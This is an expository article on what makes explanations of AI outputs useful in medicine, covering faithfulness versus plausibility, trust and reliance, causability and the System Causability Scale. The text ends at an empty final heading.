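# What makes an explanation of an AI output useful to the person who receives it

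## What an explanation of an AI output is and who receives it

An explanation of an AI output is information about what led a system to produce that output. For example, software that flags a chest X-ray as abnormal may colour the region that most influenced the result, and software that scores a patient's risk may list the measurements that raised the score. A language model may write out its reasoning step by step before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. The field that develops methods for producing such explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. Medicine is one of its main applications, partly because a doctor who acts on a program's output is still responsible for what happens to the patient.

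### Why the output comes without reasons

A typical modern AI system gets its behaviour from training, not from rules that someone wrote. Engineers choose a general form of model, usually a neural network, in which layers of simple units ("neurons") pass numbers to one another. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) describes how a learning algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on the training data. For a system that reads X-rays, the training data would be images labelled with diagnoses. The result is a large file of weights that tends to give right answers. Because the algorithm checks only the answers, the file need not contain anything a doctor would recognise as a reason.

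People who ask "why?" about a decision usually want more than its causes. *Deep opacity and AI* (Müller, 2025) gives the example of an applicant whose credit card application is rejected by a bank's system. The applicant wants a justification, which may be a good or a bad reason. Müller also distinguishes cases by who doesn't know the reason. Sometimes only the applicant doesn't know, and the bank could find out. With machine learning, the bank's own analysts may not know either, and in some cases no analyst could find out. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses "black box" for a model too complicated for any human to understand, and also for one that its owner keeps secret. In the second sense, even a three-line formula can be a black box to the hospital that buys it, if the seller keeps the formula secret.

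How well people can understand a network's computation depends on the network and on the tools they have. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* gives the usual reason networks are hard to understand, which is that each neuron connects to thousands of others and most neurons seem to do many jobs at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, are more hopeful about single neurons. They found that explaining a language model in terms of its neurons takes about as few parts as explaining it in terms of the units researchers had built to replace them. Language models can now do some of the work of interpreting networks. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained small networks on simulated patients with a bleed around the brain, planted a known relationship in most of them, and asked OpenAI's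 GPT-6 Astra what each network computed. The model recovered the relationship from the weights alone in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights, but it became unreliable at 3,457 weights. When it could run calculations, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and it did as well when it could only query a network's predictions. But networks that analyze medical images have millions of weights, and a correct general description of a network does not by itself give a doctor a reason they can use for one patient.

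### Readable models and added explanations

One option is to build a model that people can read in the first place. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives a medical example of why this matters. In the mid-1990s a large project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived; guessing gives 0.5.) But another method, which learned explicit rules, had produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive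 care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. Using the rule to decide whom to send home would have been dangerous, because asthmatics needed that care.

The researchers could delete a rule. They could also have repaired the neural network for asthma, but they had no way of knowing what else of the kind it had picked up, and they went ahead with logistic regression. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the data, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and fitted a model of the form

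risk score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

with one curve for each feature and a few extra terms for pairs of features. It reached an AUC of 0.857, slightly above logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), a method whose results are hard to read. The asthma effect turned up again, this time on a graph of its own, where an expert could flatten it or redraw it.

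The alternative is to leave the black box as it is and explain it afterwards, which the literature calls a post-hoc explanation. Often the explanation is a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin objects that the imitation must be wrong somewhere, since a perfect one would make the original unnecessary. An imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time misdescribes it in one case out of ten. Even one that always agrees could misdescribe how the original works, because two models can reach the same outputs from different inputs. In Rudin's example, a program predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record, while its imitation predicts the same thing from race.

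Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful measurements, and the 2015 pneumonia figures fit that. The figures from the 1990s show that whether a readable model is less accurate depends on which readable method is available. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" has to be checked. Researchers had made that claim about attention, a component of language models that assigns weights to words, and later work cast doubt on it.

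### One alarm, explained four ways

An invented example helps distinguish the kinds of explanation. A hospital program scores patients for pneumonia. Every patient starts at 0.10. The program adds 0.20 if the patient is over 70, 0.30 for low blood oxygen and 0.15 for raised white cells, and an alarm sounds when the score reaches 0.50. A patient with all three factors has a score of 0.75.

A feature attribution gives each input its share of the output. For an image, software draws the shares as a heat map, also called a saliency map. The pneumonia score is a plain sum, so anyone can read off the shares. Age adds 0.20, oxygen 0.30 and white cells 0.15 to the starting 0.10, for a total of 0.75. In a neural network, the effect of one input depends on the others, and each attribution method divides up the joint effect differently. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*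 (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) notes that leading methods can give different attributions for the same output.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the output to change. With normal oxygen, the patient would score 0.45 and there would be no alarm. No other single change would prevent the alarm, because the score would still be 0.55 if the patient were under 70 and 0.60 if their white cells were normal. Changing both age and white cells would also prevent it, with a score of 0.40. Even this small program therefore allows more than one true counterfactual, and somebody has to choose which to show.

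An example-based explanation shows similar past cases. The screen might list three earlier patients over 70 with low oxygen and raised white cells, of whom two had pneumonia and one had heart failure. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, names feature attribution, counterfactuals and examples as the most common types in decision support. A written rationale explains the output in prose: "Low oxygen and raised white cells in this elderly patient point to a bacterial infection of the lungs." This rationale reads well, but it mentions a bacterial infection when the program has no term for bacteria.

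An explanation of this sort describes the program, but it is easy to mistake for an explanation of the patient's condition. Oxygen through a mask may return the reading to normal and stop the alarm without treating the infection. Similarly, "asthma lowered the score" accurately described the models of the 1990s, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that asthma lowers a patient's risk.

### Four qualities that can come apart

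Suppose the program printed "alarm because of fever and a productive cough". Many doctors would accept that at once, although the formula contains neither fever nor cough. The explanation is plausible, meaning that it convinces its reader, but not faithful, meaning that it does not correctly describe what made the model produce the output. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on keeping these two apart, and they describe a judge who believes a convincing but false account of a re-arrest prediction as possibly the worst case. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. "Fever counted for nothing" correctly describes the pneumonia score, but a doctor may well find it absurd.

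An explanation is understandable if its reader can grasp the content and use it correctly. A printout reading "x₁ 0.20, x₂ 0.30, x₃ 0.15" is faithful, and most patients could do nothing with it. Feeling that one understands is a different thing again. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, surveyed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations tend to raise people's own sense of understanding, while results on tested understanding were mixed. (Causability, a term from medical AI, concerns how far an explanation gives its user causal understanding in particular.)

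An explanation is useful for a stated task if it helps the reader do that task better than they would without it. A doctor who has just measured a patient's oxygen learns little from a display showing that it was low. Even if the display is faithful, plausible and understandable, it doesn't change the doctor's decision about an X-ray.

An unfaithful explanation can be useful, so a gain in users' performance doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier with a rigged heat map that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users do better at their task because they trust the sensible-looking maps and reject the silly ones, even though none of the maps reflect how the classifier works.

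Readers cannot confirm that an explanation is faithful to the model either. *How to measure the quality of explanations of AI predictions*, from the Slovak research institute KInIT, points out that people can say whether they understood an explanation, but not whether it matches a model they cannot follow. Faithfulness therefore has to be tested by computation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that these tests should report a degree of faithfulness, because every method would fail a strict pass mark.

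### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, follow an older definition on which a person who trusts a system expects it to help them reach a goal in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. Researchers measure it with questionnaires. Reliance is behaviour, namely whether the person follows the advice. One measure of it, the weight of advice, records how far someone moves from a first estimate towards the system's:

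weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a doctor first puts the chance of pneumonia at 0.40, reads the program's 0.75 as a probability, and settles on 0.54, the doctor's weight of advice is 0.14/0.35, or 0.4.

Confusing trust with reliance leads to apparent contradictions. Scharowski and colleagues compare two experiments from 2019 that were both meant to measure trust. One counted how often people went along with the machine and found that heat maps and examples made them do so more often. The other used a survey scale and found that the explanation interface had no effect. The findings are compatible because the first experiment measured reliance and the second measured trust. In a 2003 experiment that Scharowski and colleagues also cite, people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of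 them.

More reliance is good only if the advice is right. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics because of a false alarm over-relies on the program, and one who dismisses a correct alarm under-relies on it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, use "appropriate reliance" only for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. Someone without that ability will still get good results by following every alarm from an accurate program. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, but 20 of them tested novices, so there is little evidence on experts.

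### Who receives the explanation

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts the recipients of explanations by what they know and what they are trying to do. The table applies these groups to the pneumonia alarm, with invented questions in the last column.

| Audience | Knowledge of medicine | Knowledge of the software | Task | Question about the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
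| Developer | Low | High | Find faults and improve the model | Why do so many patients with chronic lung disease set it off? |
| Clinician | High | Low | Decide about a case | Does this patient need an X-ray now? |
| Auditor | Medium | Medium | Check fairness, robustness and compliance | Does it miss more pneumonia in people under 70? |
| Patient | Low | Low | Understand or contest a decision | What did the program count, and is my record correct? |

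An explanation that is useful to one of these people can be useless to another. Brankovic and colleagues give the example of length of stay. A long hospital stay indicates a higher risk that a patient will deteriorate, so a developer should know that the model uses it, but a clinician cannot do anything about it. The same is true of age in the pneumonia score. The clinician also has to pass the explanation on to the patient. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) says that doctors who do not know what an output is based on cannot properly discuss the decision with the patient, and *Explainability in AI-enabled medical neurotechnology* calls for plain language and pictures in that discussion.

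Auditors may not need an explanation of any single case. Hospitals and regulators increasingly receive models without the data used to train them, and Liu and Yang built a test for that situation. They trained a network on simulated patient records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. These women made up about 4% of the patients. GPT-6 Astra, given a calculation tool, identified the group in all six runs.

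Researchers disagree somewhat about which explanations clinicians should get. Dhar and colleagues recommend counterfactuals for clinicians, auditors and patients, and most attribution methods for developers and auditors. Brankovic and colleagues think attributions and heat maps suit intensive care because people can take them in quickly, and doubt that anyone there has time for counterfactuals. Neither design recommendation comes from a head-to-head trial. The two groups may also have different doctors in mind, since doctors have more time to consider counterfactuals in a clinic consultation than in an emergency. In practice, many explanations never reach a clinician. In the studies that *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* reviewed, every explanation addressed a technical audience.

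### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) acknowledge that some systems need no explanation. Sorting letters by postal code, for example, is well tested, and the occasional mistake does little harm. Explanations matter when nobody can write down in advance everything the system has to get right, as with safety or fairness. For those cases, Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation, based on who takes part and what the participants do.

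Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with real users doing real tasks, such as doctors diagnosing patients with and without it. Studies in which experts do a shortened version of the task still count, which matters in medicine, where many experiments use written cases or images. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want the explanation compared with ones written by humans.

In human-grounded evaluation, people, often laypeople, do a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations or predicting the model's output for a new input. For example, a student who has studied the pneumonia shares should be able to predict that a 50-year-old with low oxygen and raised white cells scores 0.55 and sets off the alarm. KInIT uses the same term for studies of how users perceive explanations, so readers cannot tell from the label alone what an experiment measured.

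Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and instead uses a computed measure, such as the number of terms in a model, as a proxy for the quality of the explanation. This level requires the fewest resources and is by far the most common. According to Rong and colleagues, only about 20% of XAI evaluations involve human subjects. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functionally-grounded evaluation most appropriate once experiments have shown that people can interpret the kind of model in question.

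## How causability differs from explainability

The term causability comes from Andreas Holzinger, a computer scientist at the Medical University of Graz, and four colleagues from medical imaging and pathology. *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* (Holzinger, Langs and colleagues, 2019) argues that medicine needs both techniques for tracing what a program did and a way to measure how well the resulting explanations work for the doctor who reads them. The group modeled causability on usability, which software designers use to measure how well people can work with a product.

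### The two definitions

An explainable system, in the technical sense, highlights the parts of its input and inner workings that contributed to its accuracy in training or to one particular prediction. This definition does not refer to how any human thinks about the case. Causability is how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily an explanation brings a human expert to "a specified level of causal understanding" when the expert uses it in a specified setting.

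The repeated word "specified" matters because a causability score means little unless someone states who the readers were, what they had to understand and where they were working. A display that a specialist understands fully in a quiet office may mean nothing to an emergency doctor who has twenty seconds to read it.

Holzinger and colleagues also explain the three criteria. Effectiveness is whether the explanation describes the statement in adequate detail, efficiency is whether it does so with minimal time and effort, and satisfaction is how satisfactory the explanation was for making the decision. This account of effectiveness is weaker than the definition, because a reader can get plenty of detail without understanding it.

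They also separate the explainable model from the explanation interface. The model produces, for instance, a share for each input. The interface presents those shares to the doctor, and includes the wording, the colours and any option to ask for more. Causability belongs to the interface, so two hospitals could run the same model with the same attribution method and still get different causability if one has a worse interface.

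### The formal picture

Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, put the idea into symbols. They treat a statement, such as a diagnosis, as a function of three things:

s = f(r, k, c)

Here r stands for representations of a fact that nobody has observed directly, k for prior knowledge and c for context. A machine's knowledge is contained in its algorithm, while a human's is partly explicit and partly tacit. The machine's context is the technical environment it runs in, and the human's is the physical setting of the decision.

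In the invented pneumonia example from the previous section, the unobserved fact is whether the patient has pneumonia. The program's r consists of age, oxygen level and white cell count, and its k consists of three weights. The doctor's r also includes the cough and the sound of the lungs, and the doctor's k includes every similar patient they have treated. If the program flags pneumonia and the doctor suspects heart failure, the disagreement may come from r, k or c. A feature attribution shows only the program's side of the disagreement.

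Behind each statement is a model of the ground truth, which Holzinger, Carrington and Müller call m_m for the machine and m_h for the human. Ideally, the models would match, the statements would be identical, and both would agree with the truth. They give two reasons why this doesn't happen. The ground truth in a medical diagnosis is often unclear. Human scientific models also often rest on causal mechanisms, while the successful machine models rest on correlation or similarity.

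Explainability, in this notation, highlights parts of r_m and m_m. Causability refers to m_h. A human explanation poses no difficulty, since its author framed it in terms of a human model from the start. For a machine's explanation, the paper sets a condition: either the machine's model must itself be causal, or someone must define a mapping between m_m and m_h. (The 2020 text prints m_h in the first half of this condition, but the sense and the 2019 wording call for the machine's model.)

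The first option is rarely available. The group acknowledged in 2019 that most machine learning algorithms have no causal model, and Holzinger, Dehmer and colleagues (2022) add in *Information fusion as an integrative cross-cutting enabler* that a causal model covering all the factors behind an outcome is typically missing. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) still describes data-driven methods as typically capturing only correlations.

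Holzinger (2021), in *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine*, compares the mapping between machine-made features and human concepts to finding the similar areas on two completely different maps. In one of his examples, researchers at a cancer centre in Toronto trained a network on 840,000 tiles of tissue images. The network turned its input into 512 numbers, and the researchers showed that these features correlated with certain tissue structures that humans recognise. With a mapping like that, software could print "swollen liver cells" in place of "feature 207". Holzinger considers a mapping necessary but not sufficient, because understanding also depends on what the reader already knows and expects. A mapping also gives features names that doctors understand without showing that the correlations behind them are causal.

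### What a pathologist put into an explanation

The 2019 paper uses a liver biopsy to illustrate a human explanation. The diagnosis was steatohepatitis, an inflamed fatty liver, with mild scarring and a pattern that fitted alcohol damage. It ended with the question of whether the patient had a history of alcohol abuse. Holzinger and colleagues asked an experienced pathologist what he had considered relevant on the slides.

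He began with the sample, which contained ten portal fields (the areas where blood vessels and bile ducts run) that he could evaluate. He then described what was normal. The architecture of the tissue was intact, and the liver cells lay in regular plates one cell thick. He turned next to the abnormal findings, starting with fat, which filled about 30% of the tissue. Some liver cells had ballooned and contained clumps of damaged protein called Mallory-Denk bodies. Neutrophils, a kind of white blood cell, surrounded most of these cells. He also noted slight scarring, slight inflammation confined to the portal fields, and small iron deposits visible under a special stain.

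A heat map of the same slide might well colour the ballooned cells, but it would not label them or estimate the amount of fat. An uncoloured area would be ambiguous, since the program might have classified it as normal or ignored it. The map also would not show whether the sample was big enough to judge, or prompt anyone to ask about drinking, which cannot be determined from a slide.

The researchers meant the kind of explanation that doctors give one another in reports, not what a teacher tells a student or what counts as an explanation in the theory of science. This may be why the pathologist's list contains hardly any causal statements. He never writes that alcohol injured the cells, or that the injured cells attracted the neutrophils. Holzinger and colleagues place these causal relations in the "human model" that an expert acquires by training and experience. A colleague who reads the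 list can supply them, but a patient could not. The case is therefore good evidence that an explanation depends on what its reader already knows, and weaker evidence that a good explanation has to state causes.

The pathologist's list is also a single case, and nobody tested whether readers understood it better than a heat map. The paper notes that experts often cannot explain their own decisions. The pathologist may have made his judgement at a glance and reconstructed the reasons afterwards, in which case the list would be plausible but not faithful to how he made it.

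### Pearl's three levels

The 2019 paper defines causal understanding using a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and gives a medical question for each level.

| Level | Notation | Meaning | Medical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | P(y∣x) | How likely y is among cases where one sees x | What does a feature on the slide tell the pathologist about a disease? |
| Intervention | P(y∣do(x), z) | How likely y is if someone brings x about, in cases with characteristics z | If the doctor recommends this treatment, will the patient be cured? |
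| Counterfactual | P(y_x∣x′, y′) | How likely y would have been under x, given that x′ and y′ in fact happened | Was it the treatment that cured the patient? |

The paper quotes an example from Pearl in which people who took a medicine recovered faster, perhaps only because they could afford it. Some invented figures show how the levels differ. Suppose 90% of rich patients and 40% of poor patients recover whether or not they take the medicine. If 80 of 100 rich patients and 20 of 100 poor patients take it, then 80 of the 100 takers recover (72 rich and 8 poor), compared with 50 of the 100 others (18 rich and 32 poor).

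At the level of association, the medicine looks excellent, because 80% of people who took it recovered, compared with 50% of those who didn't. At the level of intervention, it makes no difference to the recovery rate, which would be 65% whether everyone or nobody took it. Even a perfect trial with 65% recovering in both groups could not answer the counterfactual question of whether the medicine cured a particular patient, because it might do nothing for anyone, or cure some people and harm an equal number.

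Holzinger and colleagues want measures of effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction for each level of the hierarchy. When the hierarchy is applied to AI, though, it matters whether a question is about the program or the patient. Anyone can rerun a program with a changed input, so what-if questions about the program have exact answers. For example, it is a counterfactual about the program to say that the pneumonia alarm would not have gone off if the patient's oxygen had been normal. But a program trained on ordinary hospital records may provide only associations about the patient, and a doctor choosing a treatment needs an answer at the level of intervention.

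### Whose property is it?

The abstract of the 2019 paper describes causability as a property of a person and explainability as a property of a system. But the paper later defines causability as a measure of what an explanation achieves, which doesn't fit that description. In 2021 Holzinger again described causability as a property of "human intelligence".

The comparison with usability suggests a better reading. Usability describes how a thing works for certain people in certain conditions, and causability can be read the same way. A door handle can be easy for an adult to use and impossible for a toddler, but that doesn't make usability a property of adults. *See What I Mean?* (2025) proposes a cognitive model of how people take in explanations. In that model, understandability is a property of the explanation and understanding happens in the user's mind, a distinction that the abstract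 blurs.

Later statements by Holzinger and his co-authors mostly agree with this. *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* (Plass, Kargl and colleagues, 2023), a review Holzinger co-wrote, paraphrases causability as "cause identifiability" and uses it as a measure of explanation interfaces. In *Human-centred artificial intelligence*, an interview with the Austrian Science Fund's magazine scilog, Holzinger said that no single explanation can suit everyone, and that explanations must adapt to what the individual already knows.

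Plass and colleagues also describe a suitable interface. A program that counts cells positive for Ki-67, a marker of dividing cells, should mark every cell it counted and let the pathologist click on the ones it got wrong. Ideally, the pathologist could also ask "why" and "what if" questions. Holzinger gives the example of asking what would happen if the cells were slightly bigger.

### Understanding the disease or understanding the model

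A more serious problem is that the 2019 paper doesn't specify whether "causal understanding" means understanding the patient's illness or the program's output. The term seems to cover both, because the paper calls for explanations like those between colleagues, which are about the patient, and also says doctors should be able to retrace the machine's decision.

Plass and colleagues mention several systems that show how much causability and explainability can differ. One program for recognising melanoma in skin images made predictions associated with the ink marks surgeons draw on the skin. If an explanation accurately reports that the ink raised the score, the doctor understands the model but learns nothing about melanoma, which ink does not cause. The explanation is still valuable because it gives the doctor a reason to discount that output.

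In another case, a program predicted survival in colorectal cancer without being given features to look for. Medical experts examined its results and found that small groups of tumour cells near fat cells marked the high-risk group. The experts learned something about the program from this, but not necessarily about the cancer, and Plass and colleagues call for validation in independent groups of patients. Even successful validation would establish only a correlation with survival, which is Pearl's first level.

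The Ki-67 counter has no such gap. Its output is meant to be the percentage of tumour cell nuclei that took up the stain, so a pathologist who has checked the marked cells has nothing more to understand about the number. The gap appears when a program predicts something from whatever features happen to work. If a model relies on correlations, a faithful explanation of it can give causal understanding only of the model.

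The definition also doesn't require the explanation to be faithful. A program could attach a good textbook paragraph on pneumonia to every alarm. Readers would quickly gain a sound causal understanding of the disease and find the paragraph satisfying. On one reading of the definition, the paragraph would have high causability even though it would not explain the alarm.

One remedy is to state what an explanation is about. Combi, Amico and colleagues (2022), in *A manifesto on explainability for artificial intelligence in medicine*, distinguish explaining the system's reasoning from explaining how the data relate to the result without reference to that reasoning. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) recommends causal reasoning about the subject matter for people who have to act, and reports that its interviewees never asked about the mechanics of the algorithm. Unlike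 the 2019 definition, it also requires an explanation to be correct about whatever it refers to, though it may leave things out. Recommending causal reasoning about the subject matter is sensible for someone who already has good grounds to rely on the system, but a doctor who is still deciding whether to believe the alarm needs to know about the ink.

### Does causal content help people decide?

The argument so far depends on causal information being helpful to the person who receives it. *How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it is, using participants recruited online. In the first experiment, 1,718 participants advised a student on how to avoid gaining weight. Of those who saw only the question, 88.8% chose the right answer, compared with 82.7% of those who also got a short text on the causes of weight change and 80.1% of those who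 got a diagram with arrows.

The next question was about controlling type 2 diabetes, which most people have never had to do. Among participants without the disease, a causal diagram raised the share of correct answers from 69.9% to 86.6%. Among the 23 participants who had it, the share fell from 61.5% to 50.0%, but with so few people the fall could easily be chance. A third experiment reproduced the main results with new participants and also asked how confident they were. The diagram reduced the share who felt very confident about the weight question from 82.6% to 69.5%, and raised it for the diabetes question from 41.7% to 68.8%. Zheng and colleagues concluded that people can use causal diagrams but have trouble combining them with what they already believe.

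A later study again found that causal information reduced accuracy on familiar topics. In *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) gave 337 people four questions on health and retirement savings. Accuracy was 61.6% with no added information, 53.5% with causal text and 50.1% with a diagram. Participants' written comments suggested that the information clashed with their prior beliefs. People whose beliefs partly matched the text did worse, while people who relied only on the diagram did better. Some of the answers counted as errors are debatable, however. A participant who thinks doctors overmedicate people could understand the diagram and still reject blood pressure medication, which was the correct answer to one question.

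Too much information may be part of the problem. In *Less is more*, Kleinberg and Marsh (2023) tested diagrams that showed only the causal paths relevant to the decision, and these led to better choices than a complex diagram or no diagram. Adding even a little more than the answer required made choices worse. Participants who asked for the most complex version did worse, so what users ask for is a poor guide to what will help them.

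None of these experiments involved doctors or the output of an AI system, so they are only indirect evidence about causability. But the problems appeared among people with experience of the topic, which clinicians have by definition. A defender of causability could reply that a diagram that confuses experienced readers has low causability for them. This is consistent with the definition, but it means giving up the idea that more causal content makes an explanation better. And since the definition covers only understanding, an explanation could score well on causability without being useful.

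There is also some evidence against the what-if questions that Plass and colleagues hope for. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, people who received counterfactual explanations understood the AI's information less well than people who saw it without an explanation. An interface where users ask their own questions might do better than one that shows ready-made counterfactuals. People do not clearly prefer causal explanations either. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) cites a 2020 pilot study in which participants liked causal explanations best as charts and least as text.

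### How far the term has spread

Causability has not kept a fixed meaning outside Holzinger's circle. Shin (2021), in *The effects of explainability and causability on perception, trust, and acceptance*, studied news recommendations and treated causability as an antecedent of explainability, roughly reversing Holzinger's order. For Holzinger, the system first exposes its workings, and causability is then the measure of how well the explanation gets across. For Shin, causability is the extent to which users can understand the explanations, and it determines which properties of explainability matter to them. Shin found that explaining why a story was recommended generated trust, while causability gave users "emotional confidence". Trust and emotional confidence are attitudes, so neither shows that users understood a cause.

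Combi and colleagues make limited use of the term in their manifesto, even though Holzinger is a co-author. They mention causability as a measure of the interface, but build their framework from interpretability, understandability, usability and usefulness.

Newer work seems to use the term mainly in connection with the System Causability Scale, the ten-item questionnaire from the 2020 paper. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) gave the questionnaire to experts and found somewhat higher ratings for understanding causality when the system provided explanations. It also found signs that human and machine decision-making might not match. The underlying ideas have spread further under other names. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes an approach called model reconciliation, in which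 the user and the system each have a model of the environment and of how the system should behave, much like m_h and m_m in the 2020 paper. It also notes that researchers do not yet fully understand what makes an explanation good and need to check explanations with real users.

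## Questionnaires that rate explanations, and how medical users are asked

The simplest way to find out whether an explanation gives people causal understanding is to ask them, but many developers don't. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 371 papers from 2017 to 2024 that applied explanation methods to cancer scans. Of these, 178 (48%) reported no check of the explanations. Of the 193 that did, 104 relied on the judgement of experts or users, 74 mixed several methods, and only 10 used quantitative metrics. Checks in this field therefore usually depend on people's opinions of the explanations, so it matters how reliable those opinions are.

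### The System Causability Scale

In 2020, Holzinger and colleagues published the System Causability Scale (SCS), which they adapted from the System Usability Scale. The SCS has ten statements about an explanation, and the user rates each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). John Brooke wrote the System Usability Scale, which also has ten statements, at the Digital Equipment Corporation in 1986, and designers still use it to rate all kinds of products.

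In the 2020 paper's example, a doctor from the Ottawa Hospital rated the Framingham Risk Tool, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from sex, age, smoking, cholesterol, blood pressure and treatment for high blood pressure. The table below paraphrases the ten statements and gives the doctor's ratings. The last column gives average ratings from *Measuring the Usability and Quality of Explanations* (Alabi, Almangush and colleagues, 2022), in which 11 people rated a tool that predicts whether early tongue cancer will come back.

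| | Statement (paraphrased) | Framingham tool, one doctor | Tongue cancer tool, mean of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The data covered all known relevant causes in enough detail | 3 | 3.36 |
| 2 | I understood the explanations in the context of my work | 5 | 3.73 |
| 3 | I could change the level of detail | 5 | 3.64 |
| 4 | I needed no help to understand the explanations | 5 | 4.00 |
| 5 | The explanations helped me understand causality | 5 | 3.36 |
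| 6 | I could use the explanations with what I already know | 3 | 3.91 |
| 7 | I found no inconsistencies between explanations | 5 | 3.64 |
| 8 | Most people would quickly learn to understand the explanations | 3 | 4.00 |
| 9 | I needed no further references, such as guidelines | 4 | 3.36 |
| 10 | The explanations arrived promptly and efficiently | 5 | 3.73 |

The score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50:

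SCS = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀) / 50

The doctor's ratings add up to 43, so the Framingham tool scores 0.86. This formula makes scores look better than they are, because nobody can give a rating below 1. Someone who strongly disagrees with everything still produces a score of 10/50, or 0.20, and someone who is neutral about everything produces 0.60. To get a scale that really runs from 0 to 1, one has to subtract the minimum first:

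rescaled score = (sum of ratings − 10) / 40 = 33/40 = 0.825

The correction is small for a high score like this one, but it matters for lower scores. Alabi and colleagues, who describe the score as running from 0 to 1, strongly recommend retraining the model and rebuilding the tool if it scores below 0.5. Their cut-off is 0.375 on the rescaled version, which corresponds to an average answer halfway between "disagree" and "neutral".

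Holzinger and colleagues acknowledge another limitation. Adding up the answers assumes that every step on the scale is the same size, but the step from "disagree" to "neutral" need not be as big as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree".

### What the score measures

The questionnaire covers only part of causability, which requires a specified level of causal understanding in a specified context. Only statement 5 is about understanding causes, and it records whether users feel they understand them. None of the ten statements tests whether users' understanding is correct. A doctor who read "asthma lowered the score" in the pneumonia project of the 1990s and wrongly concluded that asthma protects people could honestly give statement 5 the top rating.

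The 2020 paper describes its contribution as a direct measure of how useful the user finds an explanation. That is reasonable to measure, but it is weaker than causability as the same group defines it. A 2022 survey, *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*, adds that even a good measure of how causal an explanation is may not help with medical decisions, which often depend on what would happen under a different intervention.

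Because the score is a sum, high ratings for other statements can also make up for a low rating for causality. If a doctor strongly disagrees that the explanations helped them understand causality and strongly agrees with the other nine statements, the tool scores 46/50, or 0.92. That is higher than the score of the Framingham tool, which got full marks for causality.

The other nine statements cover several topics. Statement 1 is about the data, statements 3 and 10 are mostly about the interface, and statement 8 asks users to guess how other people would get on. A hospital therefore can't tell from a mediocre overall score what to fix. For scores between 0.5 and 0.7, Alabi and colleagues advise developers either to revisit the training or to redesign the web page, but developers would need the individual ratings to know which to do.

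Agreeing with an SCS statement also always raises the system's score, which is a problem because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. The System Usability Scale guards against this by alternating praise ("easy to use") with complaints ("very cumbersome to use"). The scorer takes the rating minus 1 for praise and 5 minus the rating for a complaint, then multiplies the total by 2.5 to get a score from 0 to 100. Someone who strongly agrees with all ten usability statements therefore produces a score of 50, while someone who strongly agrees with every SCS statement produces a perfect 1.0. Three of the SCS statements contain a "not" in the original, but agreeing with them still raises the score. Rewording half of the SCS statements as complaints would fix this.

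Researchers know from decades of use that a score of 68 on the usability scale is about average. The 2020 paper gives no such benchmark for the SCS, so it is hard to say whether 0.86 is good for a risk calculator. Even with a benchmark, one doctor's ratings would not be enough to tell.

### Uses and evidence of reliability

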